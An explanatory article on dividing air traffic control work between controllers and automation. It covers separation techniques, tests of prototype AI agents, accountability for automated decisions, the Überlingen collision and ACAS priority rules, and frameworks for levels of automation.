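# Dividing control between air traffic controllers and AI or machine-learning automation

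## How controllers separate and sequence aircraft, and what machines already do

Licensed air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and put them in order for runways and busy routes, mostly by giving pilots instructions over the radio. They work for a service provider, such as NATS in the United Kingdom, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, or EUROCONTROL, whose Maastricht centre handles the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. Computers have helped for decades by tracking aircraft, predicting their paths and warning of danger. Researchers have now built software that also chooses the instructions, so service providers must decide which parts of the work it should do, on which flights, and who is responsible for the result.

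### One flight from stand to stand

Several controllers handle a flight in turn, each in charge of a stretch of ground or a block of airspace, starting with the tower controller. According to *The Tower Controller*, an entry in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, the crew asks to start engines and then receives a departure clearance. A clearance is an instruction or permission given to a pilot. The departure clearance gives the route after take-off, the first level to climb to and a code for the aircraft's radar transponder. The crew repeats it aloud, which is called a readback, so that the controller can catch any misheard numbers. The controller corrects any error and insists that the crew repeat every item.

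The tower controller then picks a taxi route, which also sets the order of departure. A fast aircraft normally goes first so that it does not catch up with a slower one in the air. The controller scans the runway one last time before clearing the aircraft for take-off. During the initial climb, the tower passes the flight to an approach controller, who works from a radar display. Busy airports split the tower job, with separate positions for ground movements and for delivering clearances.

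Higher up, the flight enters en-route airspace, which service providers divide into sectors. Two people normally run a sector. The tactical controller, called the "executive" controller at many centres, talks to the pilots, issues clearances and keeps the aircraft apart. The planning controller works mainly by telephone and handles coordination, which means agreeing with neighbouring sectors on the point and level at which each flight will cross the boundary. The two have equal authority unless local rules differ, and each watches for the other's mistakes.

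SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* gives an example of a planning controller and a tactical controller working together. A flight, IVB995, is due at flight level 320 (32,000 feet on a standard pressure setting), and its requested level is 400. The planning controller sees that another aircraft, ABC123, is already at level 400 and will leave the sector at the same point, so the planned exit level for IVB995 becomes 380. A third aircraft, DJK0905, will cross the route at level 360. The planning controller therefore advises an initial climb to only 340, and the tactical controller issues that clearance when the pilot calls. A few minutes later, the tactical controller notices that IVB995 is climbing fast. After the two controllers discuss it and the pilot confirms that the aircraft can maintain the rate, the tactical controller clears it to 380. The planning controller then obtains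 a more direct route from the next sector. The tactical controller puts IVB995 on that route once it is above DJK0905, and it gets level 400 when it is clear of ABC123.

Most flights need much less attention. SKYbrary's *The Area Controller* explains that, in the simplest case, an en-route controller speaks to a flight twice, when it enters the sector and when it leaves. In between, the controller scans the traffic, spending a second or two on each aircraft and trying to leave none unattended for more than a minute. The controller looks for a problem, forms a plan, carries it out and goes back to scanning, and usually repeats this cycle for an hour or two before a break.

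Near the destination, controllers focus less on crossing traffic and more on sequencing, which means deciding the order and spacing in which aircraft reach the runway. En-route controllers can hand over several aircraft at the same point, stacked at different levels, but an approach controller cannot, because they all have to land on the same runway. If two arrivals are too close, the second may have to break off its landing because the first is still on the runway, while too large a gap keeps the second in the air longer than necessary. *The Approach Controller* describes vectoring as one remedy, in which the controller assigns headings to lengthen or shorten an aircraft's path. The tower controller then checks the runway again, clears the flight to land and gives it a route towards its stand.

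### Two aircraft crossing

The separation minimum is the smallest distance that the rules permit between two aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum used in the basic course for new NATS controllers as either 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft lose separation when they meet neither minimum. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation.

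Take IVB995 and DJK0905 again, with invented figures. Both fly level at 36,000 feet, on tracks that cross at right angles, and each covers 8 nautical miles a minute (480 knots). IVB995 is 80 miles from the crossing point and DJK0905 is 84 miles from it. When IVB995 reaches the crossing, the other aircraft is still 4 miles short, but the gap goes on shrinking for another fifteen seconds. For equal speeds at right angles, the closest distance is the difference between the two starting distances divided by √2:

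(84 − 80) / √2 ≈ 2.8 nautical miles

That is well under 5, so there is a conflict a little more than ten minutes ahead. The controller can resolve it in several ways.

The simplest way to separate two aircraft is to change the level of one. If it moves 1,000 feet up or down before they meet, the horizontal distance between them no longer matters. But the next level may be occupied, an aircraft at its cruising level often cannot climb, and flying lower burns more fuel.

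The controller could instead turn DJK0905 five degrees towards the tail of IVB995. If it holds that heading, the two aircraft pass 7.9 miles apart. The controller must still check that the turn creates no new conflict. The aircraft must also stay at least half the separation minimum (2.5 miles here) from the sector's edge, a restriction listed in SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques*. If the controllers on both sides of a boundary follow this rule, their aircraft remain at least 5 miles apart.

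Changing speed is gentler but takes longer to work. Slowing DJK0905 by 20 knots immediately gives a closest distance of 5.3 miles. If the controller waits five minutes, the same distance requires a reduction of about 38 knots, so detecting a conflict early allows a smaller intervention. A more direct route for one aircraft can replace a turn if the planned route has a bend to cut off. When one aircraft is climbing or descending through the other's level, the controller can assign a rate of climb or descent that gets it through in time. SKYbrary does not rank these methods in general, since the choice depends on the geometry, the wind and the types of aircraft, and controllers often combine them.

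### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring separation

The 20-knot solution is legal, but if IVB995 meets 5 knots more headwind than forecast, the closest distance falls from 5.3 to 4.7 miles, and separation is lost unless somebody notices and acts. Controllers add a buffer to the minimum for this reason. In the training that Carvell and colleagues describe, trainees also learn to issue clearances that should keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, whatever the wind does and however slowly a pilot responds, which controllers call ensuring separation.

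The first clearance to IVB995 was of this kind. If the radio had failed straight afterwards, the aircraft would have levelled off at 340 and passed 2,000 feet below DJK0905. The later clearance to 380 took it through DJK0905's level and so relied on its rate of climb. This is presumably why the tactical controller asked the pilot about the rate first.

The distinction between keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart matters for machines. Carvell and colleagues had NATS instructors grade two prototype software agents on simulated traffic, using a version of the trainees' examination. One agent, Falcon, had no loss of separation in any exercise, but the assessor noted multiple scenarios in which safety "was not ensured". The other, Hawk, also had no loss of separation, but the assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Counting only losses of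 separation would have given both agents a perfect score. When an aircraft's separation depends on a later instruction, a person or machine must also be there to give it, which is awkward if the software stops working or returns the flight to a person.

### What the machines in service do

Controllers already work with a good deal of automation. The main kinds are these.

| Tool | What it does | What stays with the controller |
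|---|---|---|
| Flight-data processing | Stores each flight's route, levels and clearances and distributes them to the sectors concerned | Entering clearances; agreeing anything unusual with the next sector |
| Surveillance tracking | Merges radar and other position reports into one traffic picture | Reading the picture |
| Trajectory prediction | Estimates where each aircraft will be, from its position, flight plan and clearances | Judging how far to rely on the estimate |
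| Medium-term conflict detection | Compares predicted paths and lists pairs that may come too close | Deciding whether the conflict is real, and solving it |
| Conflict probe ("what-if") | Tests a clearance for conflicts before the controller issues it | Thinking of the clearance |
| Monitoring aids | Flag an aircraft that departs from its clearance | Finding out why, and acting |
| Short-term conflict alert | Warns of a loss of separation that is close at hand | Acting at once |
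| Data link | Carries clearances and replies as text | Composing or approving the message |

The ARTAS tracking system supports about 90% of Europe's daily flights from more than 50 installations, according to a company press release on wallstreet-online, *EUROCONTROL vergibt neuen Langzeitauftrag an FREQUENTIS zur Weiterentwicklung der europäischen Luftverkehrsüberwachung* (2026).

Most of the other automated tools depend on trajectory prediction, and its errors limit what they can do. The simplest method extends an aircraft's present course and speed in a straight line. In a NASA review, *A Review of Function Allocation and En Route Separation Assurance*, Lewis, Aweiss and colleagues (2016) judged this adequate for many uses less than a minute before a loss of separation, but unusable for long-range prediction. Adding the flight plan and clearances extends the useful range to about 30 minutes,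 after which uncertainty about the wind makes the forecast unreliable. An error of 5 knots in ground speed adds up to 2.5 nautical miles in half an hour, which is half the separation minimum. The position data are also coarse. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) simulate UK airspace using radar reports that arrive every 6 seconds, in which time an aircraft at 480 knots moves 0.8 nautical miles.

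Widening the margin that a conflict detector places around each predicted path makes it miss fewer conflicts but flag more pairs of aircraft that would have passed safely. Controllers learn where a given tool errs. One told a University of Warwick professor, who recounts it in Stuff, that colleagues were nervous when short-term conflict alert was introduced, but soon gained confidence and came to know the small minority of cases in which it was wrong. (The controller put its accuracy at "98% of the time, or whatever they are", a figure given from memory, not a measurement.) The alert is a safety net for when ordinary control has failed, and collision-avoidance equipment on board the aircraft backs it up.

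People now call much of this software AI, but it is built in different ways, which affects how it can be checked. With fixed rules, programmers write down what to do in each situation. Hawk's developers interviewed controllers and instructors and turned the answers into a decision tree. With optimisation, programmers state the goal and the constraints, and the software searches for a plan that scores well. Falcon represents each flight as a string of waypoints and levels and adjusts them until the plan is safe and efficient and meets the exit conditions. Instructors found its solutions further from the techniques they teach than Hawk's, since it is more likely to produce a highly optimised path than orderly, repeatable behaviour. In machine learning, the software derives its behaviour from data. Keane and colleagues use a learned model to predict a spread of possible trajectories for an aircraft,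 whereas the older industry standard uses a physical model of the aircraft type. As described, neither of the two "AI agents", Hawk and Falcon, takes its controlling decisions from a model trained on data. An assessor can read a rule to see what it will do in a given case, but has to rely much more on tests to check a learned model.

### Whether any system in service decides

In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues wrote that "no systems exist that automate the decision-making process for controllers". They added that tools in operation predict paths and find possible conflicts but do not suggest what to do about them. Carvell and colleagues have a stake in this claim because they are building such a system, but EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, on the more automated system planned for Maastricht, also describes current aids as limited to detecting conflicts. Military & Aerospace Electronics'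 *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports simulation tests of a German Aerospace Center digital controller that carries out selected tasks by itself.

The most likely exception is SMART, an $875 million software tool that the American FAA launched in September 2026, beginning with three airports around Washington. Its recommendations go to traffic managers, who adjust routes and schedules across the whole airspace, while controllers still separate the aircraft. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the chief executive of the company building it says, "The machine never makes a decision". He is selling the product, but in Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), a retired FAA controller who doubts that it will achieve much also says that controllers still separate the aircraft.

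Based on the European and American evidence, the statement still held in October 2026 for the decisions that keep aircraft apart, but that evidence isn't worldwide. The claim about suggestions is a little too strong for sequencing, where some spacing tools show the controller a gap to aim for.

### Why service providers want more

The usual argument for automation begins with demand. European traffic will grow by 50% by 2040, according to sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026), an article promoting a project to build new control systems, and Stuff cites a prediction that air travel worldwide will more than double by 2050. Hiring more controllers is not as simple a solution as it might be in another trade, because one tactical controller normally runs a sector. Using more controllers on the same airspace means dividing it into smaller sectors, and each new boundary adds coordination. NATS could face a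 major redesign of UK airspace.

Many providers have too few staff even for current traffic. Texas Public Radio reports that the FAA is short thousands of certified controllers and that many of those it has work mandatory overtime. Maastricht plans to recruit more than 100 students over the coming years, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC reports strong performance in 2025*.

Delay is the problem that passengers notice, and US officials present SMART chiefly as a way to reduce it. But delay depends on more than the volume of traffic. Orban (2026), in *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays*, reports that Maastricht handled 842,259 flights between May and September 2026, about 5,500 a day, and more than halved its summer delays with traffic broadly unchanged. A provider that wants automation to cut delay should first find out what is causing the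 delay.

The remaining motive is to save fuel. Every aircraft has an ideal path it would fly if there were no other traffic, and the instructions that keep it clear of other aircraft often move it off that path. A controller with a full sector may leave an aircraft at an inefficient flight level because finding a better one takes attention that other flights need. Software with spare capacity to search could find a better level sooner, provided it also keeps the aircraft separated from others during the climb or descent.

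## Settling who decides, who acts and who answers for the outcome

Before a service provider divides work between controllers and software, it should settle who decides, who acts and who answers for the result. Otherwise the software can take over a decision in practice while the controller remains formally responsible for it. Suppose software proposes clearances and the procedures require the controller to approve each one. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and the software makes 150 proposals an hour (both figures are invented), checking them all would take the controller 75 minutes for every hour of proposals. The controller would therefore approve some of them unchecked, and the software would in effect be making those decisions.

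### Authority, responsibility and accountability

*The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on automated separation, uses definitions from the standards organisation ASTM. Authority is the power or right to give orders or make decisions. Responsibility is the obligation to complete an assigned task successfully. Accountability is the obligation to answer for what the responsible party did or failed to do. Liability, the legal duty to pay for injury or damage, is separate, and aviation regulations do not settle it.

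Authority and responsibility can be separated from accountability. A pilot gives an autopilot the authority to hold a course and the responsibility for doing so, and can take both back at any moment, but remains accountable throughout.

### One conflict, resolved in four ways

Take again the conflict between IVB995 and DJK0905, a little over ten minutes ahead, which a five-degree turn by DJK0905 would resolve.

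**The controller resolves the conflict.** The controller chooses the turn, issues it and watches the aircraft comply, so one person has both authority and responsibility. Several parties are still accountable. The controller answers for applying the 5-mile minimum, the pilot for flying the heading, the provider for training and equipment, and whoever set the minimum for whether 5 miles is safe.

**The controller accepts advice.** Software proposes the turn and the controller transmits it. The controller's formal authority is unchanged, but it is only real if they can practically reject the proposal. To do that, they need to see the surrounding traffic, have some idea of why the software chose DJK0905 for the turn, and have enough time. Ten minutes is plenty for one proposal, but a controller who rejects one with ninety seconds left has to find something better almost at once. It is fair to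 hold the controller accountable for missing a third aircraft that was plainly on the display, but not for an error in the flight data that nobody in the room could have detected.

**The machine acts unless vetoed.** The software now has the authority to issue a clearance, and it sends the turn by data link after, say, 20 seconds unless the controller objects. A controller who doesn't object may agree with the turn, or may have been on the telephone to the next sector. A veto leaves the conflict unsolved with less time to spare, so the procedures have to name who finds the next solution. The provider chose the 20 seconds, so it should answer for whether they were enough.

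**The machine acts alone.** It detects the conflict, picks the turn, sends it and checks that the aircraft complies. Controllers cannot reasonably answer for a decision they neither made nor saw. If the procedures let them choose when to switch the machine on, they might still answer for doing so in unsuitable conditions. The provider answers for putting the machine into service.

Lacher and colleagues sort such arrangements by the person's place in the control loop. With a human "in the loop", nothing happens until the person acts, whether or not the machine gives advice. A human "on the loop" monitors and can take full control at any time, as with the veto. When the machine acts alone, the person may be "over the loop", able to give guidance but not to take full control, or "out of the loop", able only to start and stop the system. Their example of an out-of-the-loop system is the digital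 control unit of a jet engine, which has no manual override. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has its own scale for grading AI systems.

### Why a machine cannot be the accountable party

Under one proposal, aircraft operators, not controllers, would use automation to keep their own aircraft apart. The NASA paper examines who would be accountable for that separation, to whom, and for what.

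The paper places accountability mainly on the operator, the organisation that runs the flight, and possibly on the companies that supply it with traffic information. The operator answers explicitly to the regulator, under written rules that allow formal penalties. It also answers implicitly, through custom and working relationships, to other operators and to the service provider, whose controllers would have to compensate if the operator's aircraft flew incorrectly. Accountability shifts away from individual manoeuvres, towards choosing an approved system, configuring it properly and meeting a performance standard set in advance. A companion paper proposes such a standard.

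Lacher and colleagues say that an organisation may delegate authority and responsibility to a fully automated system, but that people must remain accountable, individually or collectively. They state this more as a principle than as a conclusion, but they also explain what accountability is for, which gives a reason for the principle. After an incident, a regulator needs somebody who can explain what happened, learn from it and correct it, and who has something to lose by not doing so. Software can supply a log, but it cannot retrain staff, rewrite a procedure or lose a licence.

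A person can be accountable for an outcome without doing all the work behind it. Before a flight, the pilot answers for checking that a licensed mechanic has signed off the maintenance, the mechanic answers for the repair, and the airline answers for hiring and training. Each relies on another's qualifications. Lacher and colleagues want designers to divide automated separation into functions in the same way, until each function has one accountable party. They regard "shared" accountability as a sign that the functions were not divided far enough, and warn that it leads to confusion, gaps in safety assurance and scapegoating. They add that people should be held accountable at a point where they could have affected the outcome.

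The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the scheme, and it comes from a project that promotes the new way of flying. It does not apply the scheme to air traffic control, but if the service provider runs the machine there, the provider seems the natural counterpart of the aircraft operator. Assigning each function to a single party may also be too simple. *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, an undated opinion by the legal services of EUROCONTROL and the German service provider DFS, observes that pilots and controllers work together so closely that their legal responsibilities often overlap.

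### The legal duty to separate

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the international rules. Its Annex 11 and *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* give air traffic control units the task of preventing collisions between the aircraft they control. Each controlled flight is under one unit at a time, and a unit may not issue a clearance that would bring two aircraft closer together than the separation minimum.

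In the European Union, separate regulations cover the organisation and the individual controller. Under Regulation 2017/373, a service provider must hold a certificate, name an accountable manager, assess the safety of any change to its people, procedures or equipment, and ensure that whatever it buys from outside meets the rules. Under Regulation 2015/340, a controller must have a licence with the right ratings, a medical certificate and proof of language ability. That regulation has no licence for software, so a provider that wanted a machine to issue clearances alone would probably need either a licensed controller formally in charge of the service or a change in the rules.

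The controller's duty to the pilot depends on more than these texts. The EUROCONTROL and DFS lawyers argue that "responsible for providing separation" has a legal meaning as well as an operational one, and that the duty arises because somebody relies on the service. Pilots flying on instruments rely on the controller's instructions, unlike pilots flying visually, who get help but not control. By that reasoning, a pilot who receives a heading by data link relies on the service whether a person or a program composed the heading, so automating the decision would not remove the duty. The lawyers also report that courts settle the limits of the duty case by case, and increasingly hold controllers liable for negligence even where their manual does not mention the specific duty. A provider's own allocation of responsibilities is useful evidence in court, but judges do not have to follow it.

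Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article applies to air traffic control only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account" when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Service providers are bound by the resulting aviation rules, and the phrase "into account" gives the Commission some discretion in writing them.

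### Collision avoidance, where the machine has priority

Aviation already gives a machine's decision priority over a controller's in one situation, when aircraft are at risk of colliding. Airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS; the equipment is usually called TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to their closest approach. It can issue a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look out for the other aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

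According to training material attached to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to member states, the resolution advisory comes between 15 and 35 seconds before closest approach. Two aircraft on a collision course at right angles, each flying at 480 knots, come within the 5-mile separation minimum about 27 seconds before impact. The advisory therefore comes at about the time ordinary separation fails.

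#### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing freighter carrying two collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71. Both aircraft had been flying level at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks, under the control of the Zurich centre. The intervals in seconds given below are calculated from the times in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air-accident investigation agency.

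| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller, unaware of this, tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | ACAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Boeing descends, and the Tupolev carries on down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | ACAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
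| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio; the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | ACAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system's advisory was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed the system, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. The collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed the same authority. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. The coordinated advisories should also have kept the two apart if the Tupolev had climbed.

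The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. ICAO's position was spread across several provisions. A note on training objectives advised pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, and other guidance warned against manoeuvring opposite to the advisory, but the main rule on collision avoidance left the pilot responsible for whatever action would best avert a collision. The danger was already known from January 2001, when two wide-bodied aircraft nearly collided over Japan. In a report published eleven days after Überlingen, the Japanese investigators asked ICAO to stress that pilots should follow the advisory over a conflicting instruction.

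The controller was responsible for all of Zurich's traffic, working two positions alone while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode that removed the visual conflict alert, and he did not know it was gone. The main telephone lines were down, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict two minutes before impact could not get through. The BFU named the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as immediate causes, and the contradictory ACAS rules and the staffing as systemic causes. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss provider Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. A further review, *Final Report*, found that Switzerland had well-documented safety procedures but too little experience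 and too few staff to carry them out.

#### The rule that followed

In August 2002 ICAO asked states to make the advisory's priority clear in their own documents, and that October the BFU asked ICAO to make it a requirement. The UK's version of the rule, retained from EU law and set out in the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now explicitly requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. When a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

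Under the same rule, once the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow a resolution advisory, or the pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects. The controller resumes responsibility on acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or when the crew acknowledges a new clearance. A traffic advisory does not change the controller's responsibility, and the *ACAS II Bulletin* reminds pilots that they must still follow the controller's instructions after receiving one.

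The machine gets priority because it has information the controller lacks. The controller may not know that an advisory exists. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, adds that the system has more accurate altitude data than radar provides and reassesses its advice every second.

Responsibility can still pass before the controller knows it, because the controller learns of an advisory mainly from the pilot's radio call, which came 23 seconds late at Überlingen. The BFU therefore recommended sending advisories to the ground automatically. It is also unclear which other aircraft count as "affected". The EUROCONTROL and DFS lawyers worry that a broad reading would leave aircraft with neither an advisory nor a controller responsible for them. Under the firmer American instructions in *2-1-28. TCAS Resolution Advisories*, controllers should keep controlling nearby aircraft unless their crews report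 that they are also responding to an advisory.

ACAS is a strong precedent for setting a clear order of priority with a defined start and end. It offers only weak support for letting a machine run a sector, because it acts for well under a minute, directs only vertical manoeuvres, and usually works through a pilot who can refuse.

### The controllers' federation and the problem of nominal control

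The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) wants the controller to remain "the key element" of the system. Its *Review of Automation Policies* (2024), a working paper for its annual conference, restates the policy that automation should assist controllers and leave them in complete control of the task. A stricter 2022 policy accepts AI only as decision support that does not replace the controller's decision. That would allow a machine to advise but not to act alone. It would presumably also rule out giving the controller only a veto, since the machine would already have made the decision.

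IFATCA says that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data that they could not check, or for a loss of separation caused by an automated system's resolution advisory. The second exemption clearly applies to ACAS. If it also covers advice from ground software, it would excuse a controller who had ample time to check a bad proposal but did not, and a service provider is unlikely to accept that. The working paper proposed shorter wording but did not settle whether the exemption covers ground software.

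IFATCA represents the people whose jobs and legal exposure are at stake, which explains its policy but doesn't show that it is wrong. A more serious problem is that its two demands can conflict. Keeping the controller as the formal decision-maker keeps the controller answerable, but the more proposals the software makes, the less the controller can check them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do it.

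IFATCA could fairly reply that its policy already requires complete control, which a controller who merely approves proposals does not have. Somebody then has to test whether the controller really decides. If controllers in a simulation cannot catch planted errors in the time available, the provider should either slow the software down or stop describing the decision as the controller's. Gaube and colleagues also point out that oversight need not fall on one person in real time. Engineers can look for patterns of error across weeks of traffic, and compliance staff can enforce the rules, with each group answering for its own part.

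### A responsibility table

The table below applies this to the veto arrangement. A design team would adapt the entries to its own system and fill in the blanks. Where a row makes the controller accountable, the last column needs a figure that the team can test in simulation. If the controller cannot meet that figure, the provider is accountable instead.

| Function | Who decides | Who acts | Who answers, and to whom | What makes this fair |
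|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep flight data correct | Provider | Data staff and suppliers | Provider, to the regulator | Software flags doubtful data within __ seconds |
| Detect the conflict | Machine | Machine | Provider, to the regulator | Warning at least __ minutes ahead |
| Choose the turn | Machine | Machine | Provider, to the regulator | Log of the options considered |
| Veto the turn | Controller | Controller | Controller, to the provider and regulator | Reason and nearby traffic on one display; __ seconds free of other tasks |
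| Send the turn | Machine | Machine | Provider, to the regulator | Controller sees the message and the pilot's reply |
| Check that the aircraft turns | Machine | Machine | Provider, to the regulator | Alert after __ seconds without a turn |
| Find another solution after a veto | Controller | Controller | Controller, to the provider and regulator | At least __ minutes left before separation is lost |
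| Follow a collision-avoidance advisory | ACAS | Pilot | Pilot, to the airline and regulator | Controller and machine both learn of it within __ seconds and stop instructing that aircraft |
| Withdraw the machine from use | Supervisor | Supervisor and controllers | Provider's accountable manager, to the regulator | Written limits; __ controllers available to take over |

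## Dividing the work by function and choosing a level of automation

The responsibility table breaks the handling of one conflict into functions, such as detecting it, choosing a turn and sending the message. A design team still has to decide which functions the software should perform fully, and which it should only help with. The oldest method for making these decisions comes from a study of air traffic control.

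### Fitts's list

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) set out a research plan for the American board developing new air navigation equipment. The ten psychologists who wrote it compared what people and machines each did better to learn which functions to give to each.

They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, drawing on experience from years earlier, and working out a general rule from particular cases. They thought machines were better at speed and power, routine work, calculation, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once.

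For the conflict between IVB995 and DJK0905, the list would assign the closest-distance calculation to the machine, because it can do this quickly for every pair of aircraft in the sector. The controller would choose the solution, because that may take judgement, for example about a pilot who has sounded unsure of earlier instructions. The machine could then send the message.

Critics object that these functions depend on one another. A controller who searches the display for conflicts also learns where the other aircraft are and which are climbing, and uses that knowledge to choose a turn. If software takes over the search, the controller has to get that knowledge some other way or choose without it.

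Automation also creates new work. Somebody has to dismiss false warnings, notice when the tool has stopped, and enter each clearance so that the predictions stay correct. In *What is required from AI to bring the ATM sector beyond automation*, a presentation for the controllers' federation IFATCA, Baumgartner associates prototype tools for separating aircraft at the same level with more housekeeping and a heavier workload, which limits capacity. The slides give no measurements. Baumgartner wants designers to plan the person and the machine as a joint system instead of making them compete for each function.

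The comparison of abilities also goes out of date. Fitts and colleagues admitted that they could not foresee future machines, and wrote that no existing machine could reason from cases to a rule. Machine learning now does a version of this. By 1962 Fitts had also recognized that once people understand exactly how a person performs a function, they should be able to build a machine that does it as well or better. The human side of the list therefore partly reflects what nobody yet understands.

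People still use the list because it is short, applies to almost any system and gives an answer. The advice to design a joint system is sound, but a team can't use it to decide whether the software should choose the turn. The list is a reasonable first pass if the team then checks how each choice affects the remaining functions.

In the same report, Fitts and colleagues thought that people monitored automatic equipment poorly, because inactivity makes them bored and inattentive. They also doubted that anyone could take over in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They wanted machines to monitor people instead, for example by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected readers to dispute this and wanted experiments to settle it.

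### Four stages, each with its own level

Fitts's list assigns each function to either the human or the machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) allowed for degrees of automation. They divided the work into four stages that correspond to how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. EASA summarises this model in Issue 02 of its AI concept paper (March 2024).

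A conflict detector does nearly all the information gathering and analysis but doesn't decide or act, and a single level of automation for the whole system would hide that difference. Rating each stage separately also lets a team automate one stage without automating the others. For example, software could send the pilot a turn instruction that the controller chose, or it could choose the turn and leave the controller to read it out over the radio.

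A high level of automation in the first two stages can influence the decision even when the controller makes it. For example, software that greys out aircraft it classifies as irrelevant is only presenting information, but the controller may then overlook one of them when choosing a turn.

### The 1998 panel

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by a panel of the US National Research Council, had used a similar model two years earlier, with separate scales for information, decisions and action. The information scale depends on six features, including how far the software filters data, combines them and estimates its own confidence. The decision scale has ten levels, and the action scale has only two, manual and automated.

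| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
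| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The panel wanted riskier and more uncertain tasks to stay at lower levels of decision automation. Handing a flight to another controller has predictable consequences and carries little risk, so it can be highly automated. The consequences of a clearance are less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

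The panel also rejected availability as a reason to use a technology. It said automation should compensate for what controllers do poorly, such as noticing rare events, projecting complicated paths and holding details in working memory, while making use of their skill at solving unfamiliar problems. This approach still compares the abilities of people and machines, as in 1951. The panel used reasoning, not a trial, to support its distinction between handing over a flight and issuing a clearance.

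By the same logic, a provider could reasonably give software more freedom to issue a clearance that ensures separation, like IVB995's first clearance, to level 340, than one that relies on the aircraft's rate of climb, like its later clearance, to level 380.

### The European Master Plan's roles

The European ATM Master Plan, from the European partnership SESAR JU, sets out how Europe intends to modernise air traffic management (ATM). Its *Automation roadmap* defines four levels of automation by the role left to the person.

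At level 1, the controller is an "enhanced decision-maker" who makes every decision, using the software's overview of all the feasible options. At level 2, the "director" receives one optimal solution, improves it where necessary and makes the final decision. At level 3, the "supervisor" decides which tasks or situations to give to the software and can override it. The supervisor may also choose which aircraft the software guides, which is called flight-based allocation. At level 4, the "safeguarder" supervises a fully autonomous system. If the system detects that it may soon leave the conditions it was designed for, it suggests returning to level 3 or lower.

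SESAR JU expects European air traffic management to operate at level 0 in 2030, with machine learning gradually being introduced as support. Its target is level 2 by 2035 and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045. Levels 3 and 4 would give controllers much of the monitoring that Fitts and colleagues advised against. Level 4 also depends on the system detecting when it has reached its limits. If it doesn't, the safeguarder gets no prompt to step in.

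### EASA's levels

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority the human user keeps, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The table combines the grades in Issue 02 with Level 0, which EASA (2026) includes in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable |
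| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts, and may decide, under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person can override it when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable |

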